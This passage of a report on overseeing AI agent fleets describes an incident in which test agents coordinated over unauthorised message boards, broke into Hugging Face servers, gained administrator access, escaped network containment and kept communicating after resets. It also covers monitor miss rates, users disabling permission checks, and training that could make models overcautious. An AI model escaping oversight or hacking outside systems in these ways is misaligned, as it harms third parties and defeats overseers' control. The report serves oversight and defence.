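| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not check these classifications in detail, but they fit the messages. The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing grade and to have had no particular grievance against Hugging Face. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR describes one agent that refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human or reporting outside the group, but none did.

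### Which agents to stop

Stopping only the agents that were attacking would not have worked for long, because others were joining quickly. METR found that of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, about 20% were working on Hugging Face before one agent confirmed that it could read private files, and over 90% eventually took part. An agent on the board that had done nothing wrong by that morning was therefore very likely to join the attack by the evening.

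Removing the agents that led the attack might have slowed it without ending it. Early on July 12, a large group of agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. The group included many of the agents that had been coordinating the attack, and all 11 of the most important coordinators had stopped by that morning. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents continued and gained administrator access to OpenAI's software service on July 13.

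The case for sparing individual agents on the board is also weak. One agent vetoed, on ethical grounds, a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account. The same agent found the first working Hugging Face passwords and later the way to read private files, so one good decision was poor evidence of what it would do next.

There was good reason to stop every agent in the experiment, even though the great majority never used the board (at least 94%, if OpenAI launched at least 20,000). The agents ran on the same models, and many had the same impossible tasks and could reach the same service. The number of agents posting messages had grown from one to 53 in the first three hours. Stopping them all would also have done little harm, because they were taking a test that OpenAI could run again, and no customer depended on the results.

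A narrower halt might have achieved most of the benefit. Stopping every agent working on one of the 198 unsolved tasks would have removed most of the agents using the board and left 78% of the tasks running. OpenAI identified the pattern only afterwards, but an overseer could watch for tasks that no agent completes and set a time limit on them.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity by METR's estimate. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models were more than 100 times less likely to break into outside systems during ExploitGym tasks when they ran with the software and instructions of its commercial products. If that is right, stopping every customer's copy would have cost far more than stopping the test and prevented much less harm. The 100-fold figure comes from OpenAI, which would have borne the cost, but it is consistent with other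 evidence that a model's behaviour depends heavily on its situation.

### What a general halt involves

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the agents. On June 27, a security alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already using the software service as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the service, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the routes the agents had used, and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day, agents had reached the internet and built a new message board by a different method.

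Narrowing access failed here because the fault was partly in the model. The agents that built the new board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while an earlier board was in use, and that training had rewarded some unauthorised communication, so a new session with the same weights would tend to look for another way to communicate. The people leading OpenAI's response did not yet understand what the message board meant, so they repaired the service and restarted the same model.

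After another alert on July 19, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and blocked the test. Early on July 20, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Stopping the model everywhere took longer. OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model and its derivatives on July 25, and shut down another, little-used version from the same family on July 29. An overseer who might need to halt a fleet should therefore keep an up-to-date list of every copy and where it runs.

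On September 20, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had tested the repair. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed in the incident. The pause ended on October 1. It was the second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the earlier one, in August, when OpenAI paused some training for two weeks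 and put its largest planned run on hold.

After the break-in, OpenAI began developing tools to halt tests quickly company-wide, but someone still has to decide to use them. Under the company's new plan, staff should hear of worrying activity within 30 minutes of a monitor finding it. If the alert is severe and they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the work. An hour could therefore pass before anyone orders a halt, even if staff meet both deadlines. On July 11, an agent uploaded the file that gave access to Hugging Face's servers at 04:35, and by 05:04, 29 minutes later, the servers' passwords were on the message board.

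OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before that, in which case a response within an hour would have been fast enough. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. Automatic stopping suits tests because little is lost when one ends early, but it would be risky for agents in the middle of repairing a live system.

Pausing when in doubt will sometimes stop honest work. Suppose one severe alert arrives each week, 95% of them are false, and staff can dismiss four out of five false ones in time to avoid a pause. They would pause work needlessly about ten times a year. If each pause stopped one experiment for two hours, the total would be about 20 hours a year, much less than the 11 days of the September pause. The rule would cause much more disruption if every alert stopped the whole fleet, but OpenAI's planned tools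 would let staff halt only the agents of a particular type or those working on a particular task.

### Returning a cleared agent to work

Once an investigation has cleared an agent, the overseer can restart its session from the last point saved before the flag. If the system saves the agent's state every 50 actions, the agent repeats about 25 on average. Before restarting, the overseer should check which of those actions had effects outside the session, so that the agent does not, for example, send the same payment twice.

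A rerun can also show whether new safeguards would catch the original problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI used those failures to design new tests, and it also put a new monitoring system in place and replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low in severity. One miss was an unsuccessful attempt to get into other employees' computing environments without a good reason, which an outside reviewer might have rated as more serious.

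If the agent was honest but had read something harmful, the overseer should restart it from a copy saved before it read the text. Restarting won't fix a fault that came from training. The overseer should also clean up the agent's environment. Some agents in the July incident went back to an earlier state when their environments reset, but their messages stayed on the board, where they could read them again. On July 19, agents running on a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's software service and used them to regain administrator access.

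The effects of a flag can remain in several places after the agent is back at work. A main agent may still have a warning attached to results that turned out to be sound, and it will keep treating them as doubtful until someone withdraws the warning. Blocks that proved false should be subtracted from the session's total, or they will bring the agent closer to the limit of 20. The overseer should also restore any access the agent lost, which is easy to forget because an agent without that access may simply do less.

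The monitor may need correcting as well. In one version of the system in *When Agents Go Rogue*, the profile of normal behaviour is updated after every round, with a 70% weight on the previous profile and 30% on the agents that the detector has just passed. An honest agent with an unusual job, once flagged, contributes nothing to that profile, so the detector is likely to flag it again. The overseer could break this cycle by adding the agent's work to the examples of normal behaviour, but should do so only after an independent check has cleared the agent. Otherwise, a patient attacker could gradually train the monitor to accept hostile behaviour as normal.

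## Keeping people and agents willing to cooperate

Monitoring also affects people and agents that nobody flags. An overseer relies on employees to report odd behaviour and keep safeguards on, and on agents to do valid work and report the problems they find. Strickland's experiment suggested that watching workers can lower a supervisor's trust in them. Other researchers have studied how control and monitoring change the workers themselves.

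### What monitoring does to employees

Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested what happens when an employer imposes a minimum standard instead of relying on goodwill. In their game, a worker started with 120 points and could give any number of them to an employer, who received two points for each point given. Before that, the employer chose whether to leave the worker free or to require a minimum gift. Different groups played with different minimums:

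| Minimum the employer could require | Average gift from free workers | Average gift from controlled workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Most workers gave less under control, and most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust. Purely selfish workers would have given nothing when free and the minimum when controlled, so control would always have increased what they gave. The lowest minimum did the most harm because it offended generous workers and got very little out of selfish ones.

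The losses may usually be smaller than this. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the two milder versions with 476 people and found that the hidden costs were rarely large enough to cancel the benefits of control. The game also tests a rule between strangers rather than surveillance in a long-term job.

*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of more than 100 American employees. Those who were monitored at work were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, work slowly on purpose and steal equipment. Employers may monitor more where rule-breaking is already common, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave another 200 employees tasks with an opportunity to cheat, and the half who were told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more.

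Monitored participants were also more likely to say that the person in charge of surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. Thiel and colleagues conclude that monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility for their actions. Monitored participants cheated less if they felt the administrator had treated them fairly, by speaking to them respectfully and paying the promised reward. The researchers accept that monitoring can deter specific misconduct that carries a known penalty, such as theft by restaurant workers.

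Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, suggest that the average effects are small. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, combined 73 samples with 17,512 people. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction*, combined 70 samples, many of them probably the same. Both measured how strongly monitoring correlates with each outcome, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship:

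| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Performance | 0.05 | −0.01 |

Only the increase in stress is clear in both. If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54% of the monitored half had above-average stress, compared with 46% of the others. Siegel and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and harmful conduct at work, such as wasting resources. Nearly all of the 11 samples behind that figure came from outside the laboratory, so some of the correlation may arise because employers choose to monitor difficult workplaces.

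In the analysis by Ravid and colleagues, employees had more positive attitudes when monitoring was open and less invasive. Monitoring for safety or administrative purposes had a correlation of 0.20 with performance on the main task, compared with −0.05 for monitoring without a stated purpose. The performance gains are doubtful, though, because the researchers' later, larger analysis found no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

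Individual studies have linked monitoring to better performance. *The Invisible Eye?* (Bhave, 2014), a pair of field studies, found that call-centre employees performed better when they were assessed more often. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025) surveyed 223 employees in China twice and found that they performed better where there was more monitoring, whether its purpose was to help them develop or to prevent misconduct. Neither result comes from an experiment, and good managers may both monitor more and help their staff in other ways.

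Monitoring employees is unlikely to cause a revolt, but it is also unlikely to make them work better, so an overseer has to justify it by the harm it prevents. Checking who opens password files is easier to justify this way than recording everything people type.

### Support as a security measure

*The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore et al., 2016), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, examines ways to reduce insider risk without more control. It describes monitoring, restrictions and punishment as negative incentives, which force employees to act in the organisation's interest. Positive incentives, such as recognition and fair treatment, make employees want to do so. The paper focuses particularly on perceived organisational support, an employee's belief that their employer values their work and cares about their well-being.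 In the researchers' survey, organisations that offered more support tended to have less deliberate misconduct by insiders.

This evidence is weak because the survey was small and exploratory, and a correlation does not show that support prevented the misconduct. Frequent misconduct can make managers less supportive, and layoffs could both reduce support and increase misconduct. Support also would not stop every spy. Ames became rich from spying, and a kinder supervisor in Rome is unlikely to have outweighed what the KGB paid him. But debt was one of Hanssen's reasons for returning to espionage, and an employer can help with debt.

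Support doesn't have to work very well to be worthwhile, because treating honest employees fairly does them no harm, whereas a monitor that catches one thief may also put hundreds of honest employees under suspicion.

### Complaints and whistleblowing

Critics of the US government's insider-threat programs fear that the programs deter whistleblowers. An employee preparing a complaint may search files outside their usual work, copy documents and contact an outsider, and a spy may do the same. Legitimate complaints are far more common than espionage. Suppose 200 of an agency's 100,000 employees prepare a complaint in a given year and one is a spy. A monitor that is as likely to flag a complainant as a spy would flag 200 complainants for every spy.

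Officials reply that the programs look for unusual behaviour, not dissent, and that the law already protects people who complain through approved channels. A 2012 presidential directive forbids agencies to retaliate against such employees, including by revoking their access to classified information.

Senator Charles Grassley told the Senate in April 2014 that the head of the FBI's insider-threat program had said at a briefing that whistleblowers had to register to be protected, and that the program would then know to avoid them. This did not reassure Grassley, who had never heard of such a requirement. He added that the FBI's officials walked out of the briefing after about ten minutes.

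Registration would also remove the anonymity that some people want, and a ban on retaliation does little to reassure an employee who expects the monitor to expose them before their complaint is ready. It is hard to establish how many complaints the programs have deterred, because complaints that are never made leave no record. An organisation can reduce the problem by keeping its monitor out of messages to inspectors and lawyers, and by having someone outside the program review any flag on a person who has recently complained.

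Employees also hesitate to report one another. They may fear revenge, worry that a colleague will lose their job or assume that someone else has already spoken up. Reporting an AI agent ought to be easier, but it can still cause trouble for the person who does it. If every report stops a team's agents for a week, the team will soon stop reporting small oddities. A quick check and a limited response, such as removing the agent's access to passwords, would make reporting much less disruptive. The person who reported the problem should also be told the outcome, as should the employee whose instructions the agent was following, who may otherwise assume the worst.

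### Which effects could carry over to agents

Most explanations of the human results involve feelings or ambitions. People resent distrust, and they find monitoring stressful partly because it can affect their pay and promotion. An agent has no pay or promotion to lose. It might imitate resentment, because it learned from human writing in which distrusted people become defensive, but an overseer has no good reason to assume it will.

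Training can make a model overcautious, whether or not it has feelings, if the developers penalise it for flags without checking whether the flags were correct. Suppose they subtract one point each time the monitor flags a session, and award 0.05 points for reporting a security problem. An agent that finds an exposed password has to mention it in the report, so the monitor wrongly flags one such report in ten. Reporting therefore earns 0.05 points and loses 0.1 on average, and training will teach the model not to report such problems. Training can also discourage valid work that looks like an attack, such as deleting old accounts or testing a firewall. To avoid this, developers could penalise only the flags that a separate check has confirmed.

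A model may also become more careless. Thiel and colleagues found that monitored people placed responsibility on whoever was watching, and agents might do something similar. An agent told that a monitor will block anything dangerous may try a command it isn't sure is safe and leave the decision to the monitor. That would be a mistake if the monitor misses one dangerous action in six. Nobody appears to have tested whether agents do this.

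Positive incentives may work for agents as well. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks and were trying to get a passing grade. An agent that can earn credit for showing that a task is impossible has less reason to cheat.

People disagree about whether suspicion can wrong the agents themselves. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026), Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. It has still banned extreme and pointless cruelty towards them. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he also considers it very dangerous to protect models' welfare, because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. If Anthropic's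 doubts are justified, a false accusation could do harm that the earlier calculations left out. The only harms are the lost work and the effects on people if Suleyman is right. Avoiding needless harshness is a small burden on an overseer in either case, and neither view is a reason to leave a dangerous agent running.

### Telling a model that it is being watched

Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 measure what changes when a model is told that someone is monitoring it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) is the larger of two such studies, with 11 models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and explained its reasoning. The questions contained hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a user who is usually right had chosen it. An honest explanation would mention the hint.

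Models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of explanations under ordinary instructions and in 21.8% when the instructions added that researchers were monitoring and logging their reasoning. That difference could easily be due to chance. Results varied by model, with Claude Opus 4 rising from 7% to 15% and Grok 4 falling from 21% to 18%. In a further test of several stronger warnings, the most effective raised the rate by only 6.3 percentage points.

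Mehta then told the models to look for hints and report any they found. All of them reported the hints every time, but in a smaller test, accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points and the models chose the hinted wrong answer 23.7 points more often. Drawing a model's attention to a suspicious message may therefore make it more likely to follow the message.

The models also seemed to report hints in 68.2% of questions that had none, but this figure is probably too high. Mehta's program searched the explanations for words such as "hint" and "notice", so it could have counted explanations in which the model said it noticed no hints. The same flaw could have inflated the perfect score on questions that did contain hints. The flaw does not affect the drop in accuracy, which depends only on the answers.

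Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, studied language instead of honesty. They ran 100 debates in which four copies of GPT-5.2 discussed whether AI is conscious. At the start, they told the agents who, if anyone, was observing them. They measured the variety of the agents' vocabulary by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words, and compared the first round with the last.

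Variety rose by 24.9% when the notice said university researchers were monitoring the debate, by 22.2% when it said an automated system was, and by 17.7% when the researchers were only an audience. Agents with an audience also wrote the longest messages. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo conclude that the model responds more strongly to human evaluators than to automated ones. But the gap between the two monitoring conditions is small, and their main statistical test shows only that the five conditions were not all alike. They also describe the automated-monitoring condition inconsistently, in one place calling it a reworded version of a condition without monitoring.

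A richer vocabulary makes no difference to most organisations. They need to know whether a warned agent refuses more valid tasks, finishes fewer of them or reports fewer problems, and these two studies do not establish that. In the chess experiment, agents did think longer and make more serious errors after a warning, but that warning was about their teammates.

An overseer can measure how a notice about monitoring affects agents by giving copies of the same agent the same tasks, with and without the notice. Some of the tasks should look risky but be legitimate, and others should contain a problem worth reporting. If agents finish 95% of their tasks without the notice and 92% with it, the overseer needs about 1,060 runs under each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with a thousand agents could do that in a day, whereas a similar experiment on its employees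 would be slow and would probably annoy them.

Even a small increase in refusals can be expensive. Suppose each of the thousand agents does ten tasks a day, a notice makes them refuse one valid task in 100, and each refused task takes $20 of a person's time. The notice then costs $2,000 a day. If a subverted agent would do $1 million of damage, the notice must prevent at least one such loss every 500 days to be worthwhile. Mehta's results give little reason to expect that a general warning makes models more open, and it also alerts a hostile agent to be careful. So an overseer should normally leave the warning out and tell agents only what they need to know to do their work, such as which actions require approval.

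Employees will probably find out about a hidden monitor and will then have good reason to distrust their employer. According to a survey that Thiel and colleagues cite, explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring can raise employees' acceptance of it by about 70%.

### Users who switch the checks off

The people who work with a fleet can also turn off a burdensome check. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. It also found that 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer.

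By June, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had also written at least one rule that approves certain commands automatically, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules allowed every shell command. Far more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A user may see such a broad rule as a small convenience without realising that it removes almost all of the protection.

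Anthropic published these figures to support its case for auto mode. Some users turn the checks off inside an isolated environment where mistakes do little harm, so the figures don't mean that a quarter of sessions are dangerous. But they are too large to blame on a few reckless people.

Individual users' accounts suggest impatience more than hostility. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which Anthropic also published, engineers at the self-driving company Nuro hated approving requests one by one, but Nuro considered skipping the checks too dangerous. One of the engineers, Kai Zhou, built a filter that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. At Gusto, Chad Kunsman wanted the speed of working without checks but worried about planted instructions. He now uses auto mode for most work and still verifies every action himself when he changes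 live systems. Anthropic had an interest in featuring satisfied customers, but these two employees paid attention to safety once they no longer had to approve everything.

A check that people tolerate can protect an organisation better than a more accurate one that they avoid. Suppose a strict monitor catches 83% of hostile actions when it is on, but people turn it off for a quarter of sessions. If hostile actions are spread evenly across sessions, it catches 62% of them overall. A milder monitor that catches 75% would do better if everyone left it on. The strict monitor would do even worse if people mostly turned it off for long, complicated jobs, where an agent has more opportunities to do damage.

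Anthropic has removed some of the reasons to avoid its monitor. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. The extra text that the monitor processes no longer counts against the allowance of individual and team subscribers. Auto mode also suspends the broadest approval rules while it is running, so a rule someone wrote months ago in frustration can't let commands skip the monitor.

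An organisation could instead forbid its staff to turn checks off, and investigate anyone who does. A ban may be right for agents that handle payments or live systems, but it would be almost useless for finding malicious employees. If a quarter of honest users turn the checks off, the likelihood ratio is only 4 even if every malicious user does too. With one malicious user in 10,000, the organisation would investigate about 2,500 honest people for each malicious one. It would be more useful to ask some of those 2,500 which requests had annoyed them.

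## Checking whether the monitoring program works

An overseer who has won people's cooperation still needs to know whether the monitoring catches anything. The US government has run insider-threat programs for more than a decade. Outside auditors have examined several of them and learned a lot about whether offices followed the rules, but little about how many traitors the programs missed or how many loyal employees they harmed.

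### From a workplace to DITMAC

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave a huge collection of classified documents to WikiLeaks. Congress then told the Defense Department to set up an insider-threat program, and in October 2011 President Obama ordered every executive agency to have one. Six minimum standards followed in 2012, requiring each agency to appoint a senior official, staff the program, give the staff access to relevant records, combine and analyse the information, monitor activity on its networks and train its employees.

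The Defense Department added a central office, the DoD Insider Threat Management and Analysis Center (DITMAC), after a gunman with legitimate access killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. An employee who notices worrying behaviour tells a supervisor or the local security office, which passes the report to an insider-threat "hub", such as the Army's or the Navy's. The hub checks whether the person counts as an insider and whether the incident meets any of 13 reporting thresholds, which range from terrorism and leaks to sexual assault and erratic behaviour. If so, the hub must report the incident to DITMAC, which alerts any other part of the department with a connection to the person. DITMAC also recommends a response, which the hub carries out, according to *DOD Insider Threat Management and Analysis Center (DITMAC)*, a page from DCSA, the agency that houses the center.

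### Reports that never arrived

*Insider Threats* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined six parts of the department. All six had begun to adopt the minimum standards, but only three had established what normal activity looked like. Without that baseline, abnormal activity is hard to recognise. The department had also not documented the gaps in its programs, as the law required. An agency could meet all six standards without catching anyone, because they specify what a program must have without setting how well it must perform.

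The department's own inspector general later checked whether incidents reached DITMAC, and published the results in DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD Component Insider Threat Reporting* (2022):

| Hub | Incidents it should have reported | Incidents it had not reported by March 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Army | 54 | 9 |
| Navy | 67 | 26 |
| Marine Corps | 30 | 23 |
| Defense Logistics Agency | 25 | 12 |
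| Defense Health Agency | 24 | 15 |
| Total | 200 | 85 |

The auditors picked 143 incidents that had supposedly gone to DITMAC and 72 that had not, rather than choosing at random, so these figures do not mean that 42% of all incidents went unreported. They found 85 unreported incidents, so at least 13 of the supposedly reported ones had apparently never reached DITMAC.

Reports that did arrive were often late. Of the 102 with usable dates, 24 took 30 days or less and 26 took more than a year. Army officials said one unreported incident was not high risk, although their tracking system labelled it as high risk. The Navy hub did not report another because prosecutors had dropped the charges. The auditors still counted this as a failure, since the threshold made no exception for dropped charges. They were checking compliance and did not assess whether reporting such a person would have made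 anyone safer.

Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019), in *Personnel Security Underreporting*, took a different approach. They started from serious events in other Defense Department databases and looked for a matching report in the system that held security clearance records. These are the results under their most generous matching rules:

| Event | Number of events | Share with a matching security report |
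| --- | --- | --- |
| Army criminal investigation | 78,484 | 34% |
| Positive drug test | 64,918 | 9% |
| Discharge for drugs | 20,875 | 35% |
| Alleged sexual assault | 9,523 | 19% |
| Arrest found by automated checks | 687 | 14% |

Between 65% and 99% of events had no matching report, depending on the event and the matching rule. The highest figures come from strict rules, such as requiring a report in one particular category during the month before a discharge, so the lower end of each range is more credible. Even so, most events went unreported in every database. Dickerhoof and colleagues could not tell whether the missing reports had harmed security or whether commanders had dealt with the problems themselves.

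### What continuous vetting counts

The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every few years. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal and other records alert security staff to new problems. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the reinvestigations ended in June 2026, with a few exceptions, and 78% of the workforce was in continuous vetting by then.

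*Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* (2026), an article on a job board for people with security clearances, reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 enrolled people each quarter. ExecutiveGov reports that 948,000 contractor employees make up roughly a quarter of those enrolled, which implies about 3.8 million enrolled people and some 43,000 new alerts a quarter.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) uses "actionable" only to distinguish new alerts from those that repeat an earlier report. It does not count the alerts that proved harmless, the clearances withdrawn because of alerts, or the dangerous people the checks missed.

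An accurate alert can still be a poor sign of disloyalty. The FBI's Rap Back service, which sends notices of new arrests and other criminal records, covered more than 602,000 people and produced 2,232 alerts during part of 2024, according to ClearanceJobs Blog's *Security Clearance Process* (2024). Almost all of these alerts were probably for people who had a new criminal record, but if known spies are as rare as one in 108,000 cleared people, hardly any were for spies.

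Data on outcomes are harder to find than data on alerts. For the 2017 fiscal year, ClearanceJobs lists 10,230 adverse reports about contractor employees and 56 interim suspensions in process. If every suspension came from one of those reports, about one report in 180 led to a suspension, but the figures do not show where the suspensions came from. An interim suspension does not establish that the employee did anything wrong. Officials have also cited individual successes as evidence that the system works. The example in FEDmanager's *Continuous Vetting For All DOD Security Clearance Holders In New DCSA Program* is an alert about a person wanted for attempted murder, which arrived a day after the warrant. The alert was useful, but a program covering millions of people would produce some dramatic successes even if it missed most of the people it was looking for.

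The number of alerts awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. A security manager at the contractor MANTECH said in September that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new jobs. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors have asked how long alerts take to resolve. Without that figure, nobody can calculate how much harm false alerts do.

Even the figures that agencies do collect may be wrong. GAO later reviewed clearance data from seven agencies and found that more than 60% of it was unreliable, and that 86% of the data on how long clearances took was inaccurate.

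### The loyalty program of 1947 to 1953

An earlier and larger program began in March 1947, when President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal civilian employees and applicants. By 1953 the government had checked more than 4.7 million people and sent about 26,000 cases to loyalty boards. It dismissed or refused to hire about 560 people, and thousands of others resigned or withdrew their applications before their cases ended. In 1950 Seth Richardson, who chaired the Loyalty Review Board, told a Senate subcommittee that checks on some three million people had uncovered no cases of espionage.

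There were spies for the program to find, such as Judith Coplon, who worked at the Justice Department and passed information to Soviet intelligence until the FBI arrested her in 1949. Decoded Soviet messages had led the FBI to her. Supporters could reply that the program was meant to remove disloyal employees of any kind, and that it may have deterred some spies.

The number of dismissals doesn't measure whether the program worked, because it includes any loyal employees whom the boards misjudged. Employees whom the boards cleared might still have spent months under suspicion, paid a lawyer and lost friends, and the number cleared doesn't measure that harm.

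### Why a count of cases is misleading

The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an association of agencies and contractors, informally surveyed people who run insider-threat programs, and only 32% said they could determine whether their program was effective (*Measuring the Effectiveness of Insider Threat Programs*, 2022). INSA warns against counting activities that do not help anyone make a decision, and accepts that metrics cannot prove how many incidents a program prevented.

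The number of cases opened is especially misleading when harmful cases are rare, because almost all of the cases are false alarms. Suppose again that a company's agents take 100,000 reviewed actions a day, one of which is hostile, and that every flag opens a case:

| Monitor | False-positive rate | Cases opened per day | Chance of catching the hostile action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.4% | about 401 | 83% |
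| Broken, so that it never catches hostile actions | 0.4% | about 400 | 0% |
| Noisier | 0.8% | about 801 | 83% |
| Improved | 0.2% | about 201 | 95% |

A manager who judged these monitors by cases opened would prefer the noisier one and would not notice that the broken one had failed.

A falling count can be just as ambiguous. INSA gives the example of a company that clarified its rules on USB drives and other removable media, trained its staff, and then saw attempts to connect such devices fall by 25%. The training may well have worked, but some employees might have switched to personal email, which would leave the company no safer.

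INSA also recommends measuring unintended effects, including interference with whistleblowing and damage to relations with employees. Government programs have needed such measures for years. FAS (2016) reports that advocacy groups asked the intelligence agencies' inspector general to investigate whether insider-threat programs had targeted whistleblowers, which an organisation could not determine from records of its successes alone.

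### Planting known cases

An overseer of AI agents can directly measure how often a monitor misses harmful behavior by planting harmful-looking sessions and counting how many it fails to flag. For example, an auditor could have an agent copy a fake password to an outside address that the company secretly controls. OpenAI seems to do something similar, since many of the alerts that reached its staff were deliberate tests.

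Small tests allow only rough conclusions. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of getting through n independent test cases without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. With 60 cases and a miss rate of 5%, that chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A perfect score on 60 cases therefore makes a miss rate much above 5% unlikely, but leaves anything below that plausible. At the usual 95% confidence level, the limits are:

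| Planted cases, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When the monitor misses some cases, its true miss rate could be higher or lower than the measured one. For Anthropic's 52 overeager actions, the measured rate was 17%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Measuring such a rate to within three percentage points would take roughly 600 cases.

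Small tests also make it hard to detect a change. If a monitor misses 6 of 60 planted cases in one quarter and 12 of 60 in the next, its measured miss rate has doubled, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The auditor should run more cases before concluding that the monitor has gotten worse.

The planted cases should test the people as well as the monitor. The Defense Department's hubs already had the 85 incidents that never reached DITMAC, so a test that ended when a report reached a hub would have missed the failure to pass them on. If a monitor flags 90% of planted cases, reviewers recognise 70% of those, and someone acts in time on 80% of the recognised cases, the program stops only about 50% of the planted cases.

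These tests can cause false accusations of their own. The auditor should keep a sealed list of planted cases and end each test before anyone stops a fleet or accuses an employee. Afterwards, the auditor should remove the planted flags from the agents' records.

The main weakness of planted cases is that they include only attacks the auditor has thought of. Developers who write the tests for their own monitor will tend to leave out whatever they overlooked when they built it. Some cases should therefore come from real incidents and from people who have never seen how the monitor works.

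### Reviewing sessions that nobody flagged

A random sample of unflagged sessions can reveal problems that no one thought to test for, and it works well for common ones. If 2% of unflagged sessions contain an action that the user had not authorised, a sample of 300 should contain about six such sessions.

A small sample of unflagged sessions will probably miss rare sabotage. If one unflagged session in 10,000 is hostile, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. Finding nothing in 300 of 100,000 sessions doesn't rule out about 1,000 hostile ones, even if the reviewers recognise every hostile session they read.

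The overseer can get more from the same effort by concentrating on the sessions that could do the most harm. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 sessions had access to payments. If reviewers read a random 300 of those and find no hostile ones, the overseer can be 95% confident that no more than eight of the 1,000 are hostile. The other 99,000 sessions still need a small sample, because an attacker could otherwise work there without being caught.

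Reviewers should not know which sessions the monitor passed, because knowing could influence their judgment. The auditor can mix flagged sessions and planted cases in with the passed ones, which also shows how often reviewers miss something. GAO had two analysts rate each Defense Department program separately before comparing their scores. Having two reviewers rate an agent's log the same way would show how much they disagree.

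Another check is to compare the monitor's findings with a second record, as Dickerhoof and colleagues did. Customer complaints, bank records and outage reports can all expose harm that the monitor missed. Suppose the monitor found 30 harmful sessions in a year and these other records exposed 20, including 12 that the monitor had also found. The monitor then caught 60% of the sessions in the other records. If it caught the same share of all harmful sessions, there were about 50 in total, and about 12 of them appear in neither record.

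That estimate assumes the two records are independent. In practice, conspicuous harm is more likely to appear in both, and harm done by a careful saboteur may appear in neither, so the monitor's real detection rate is probably lower than 60% and the real total higher than 50.

### Recording what each flag led to

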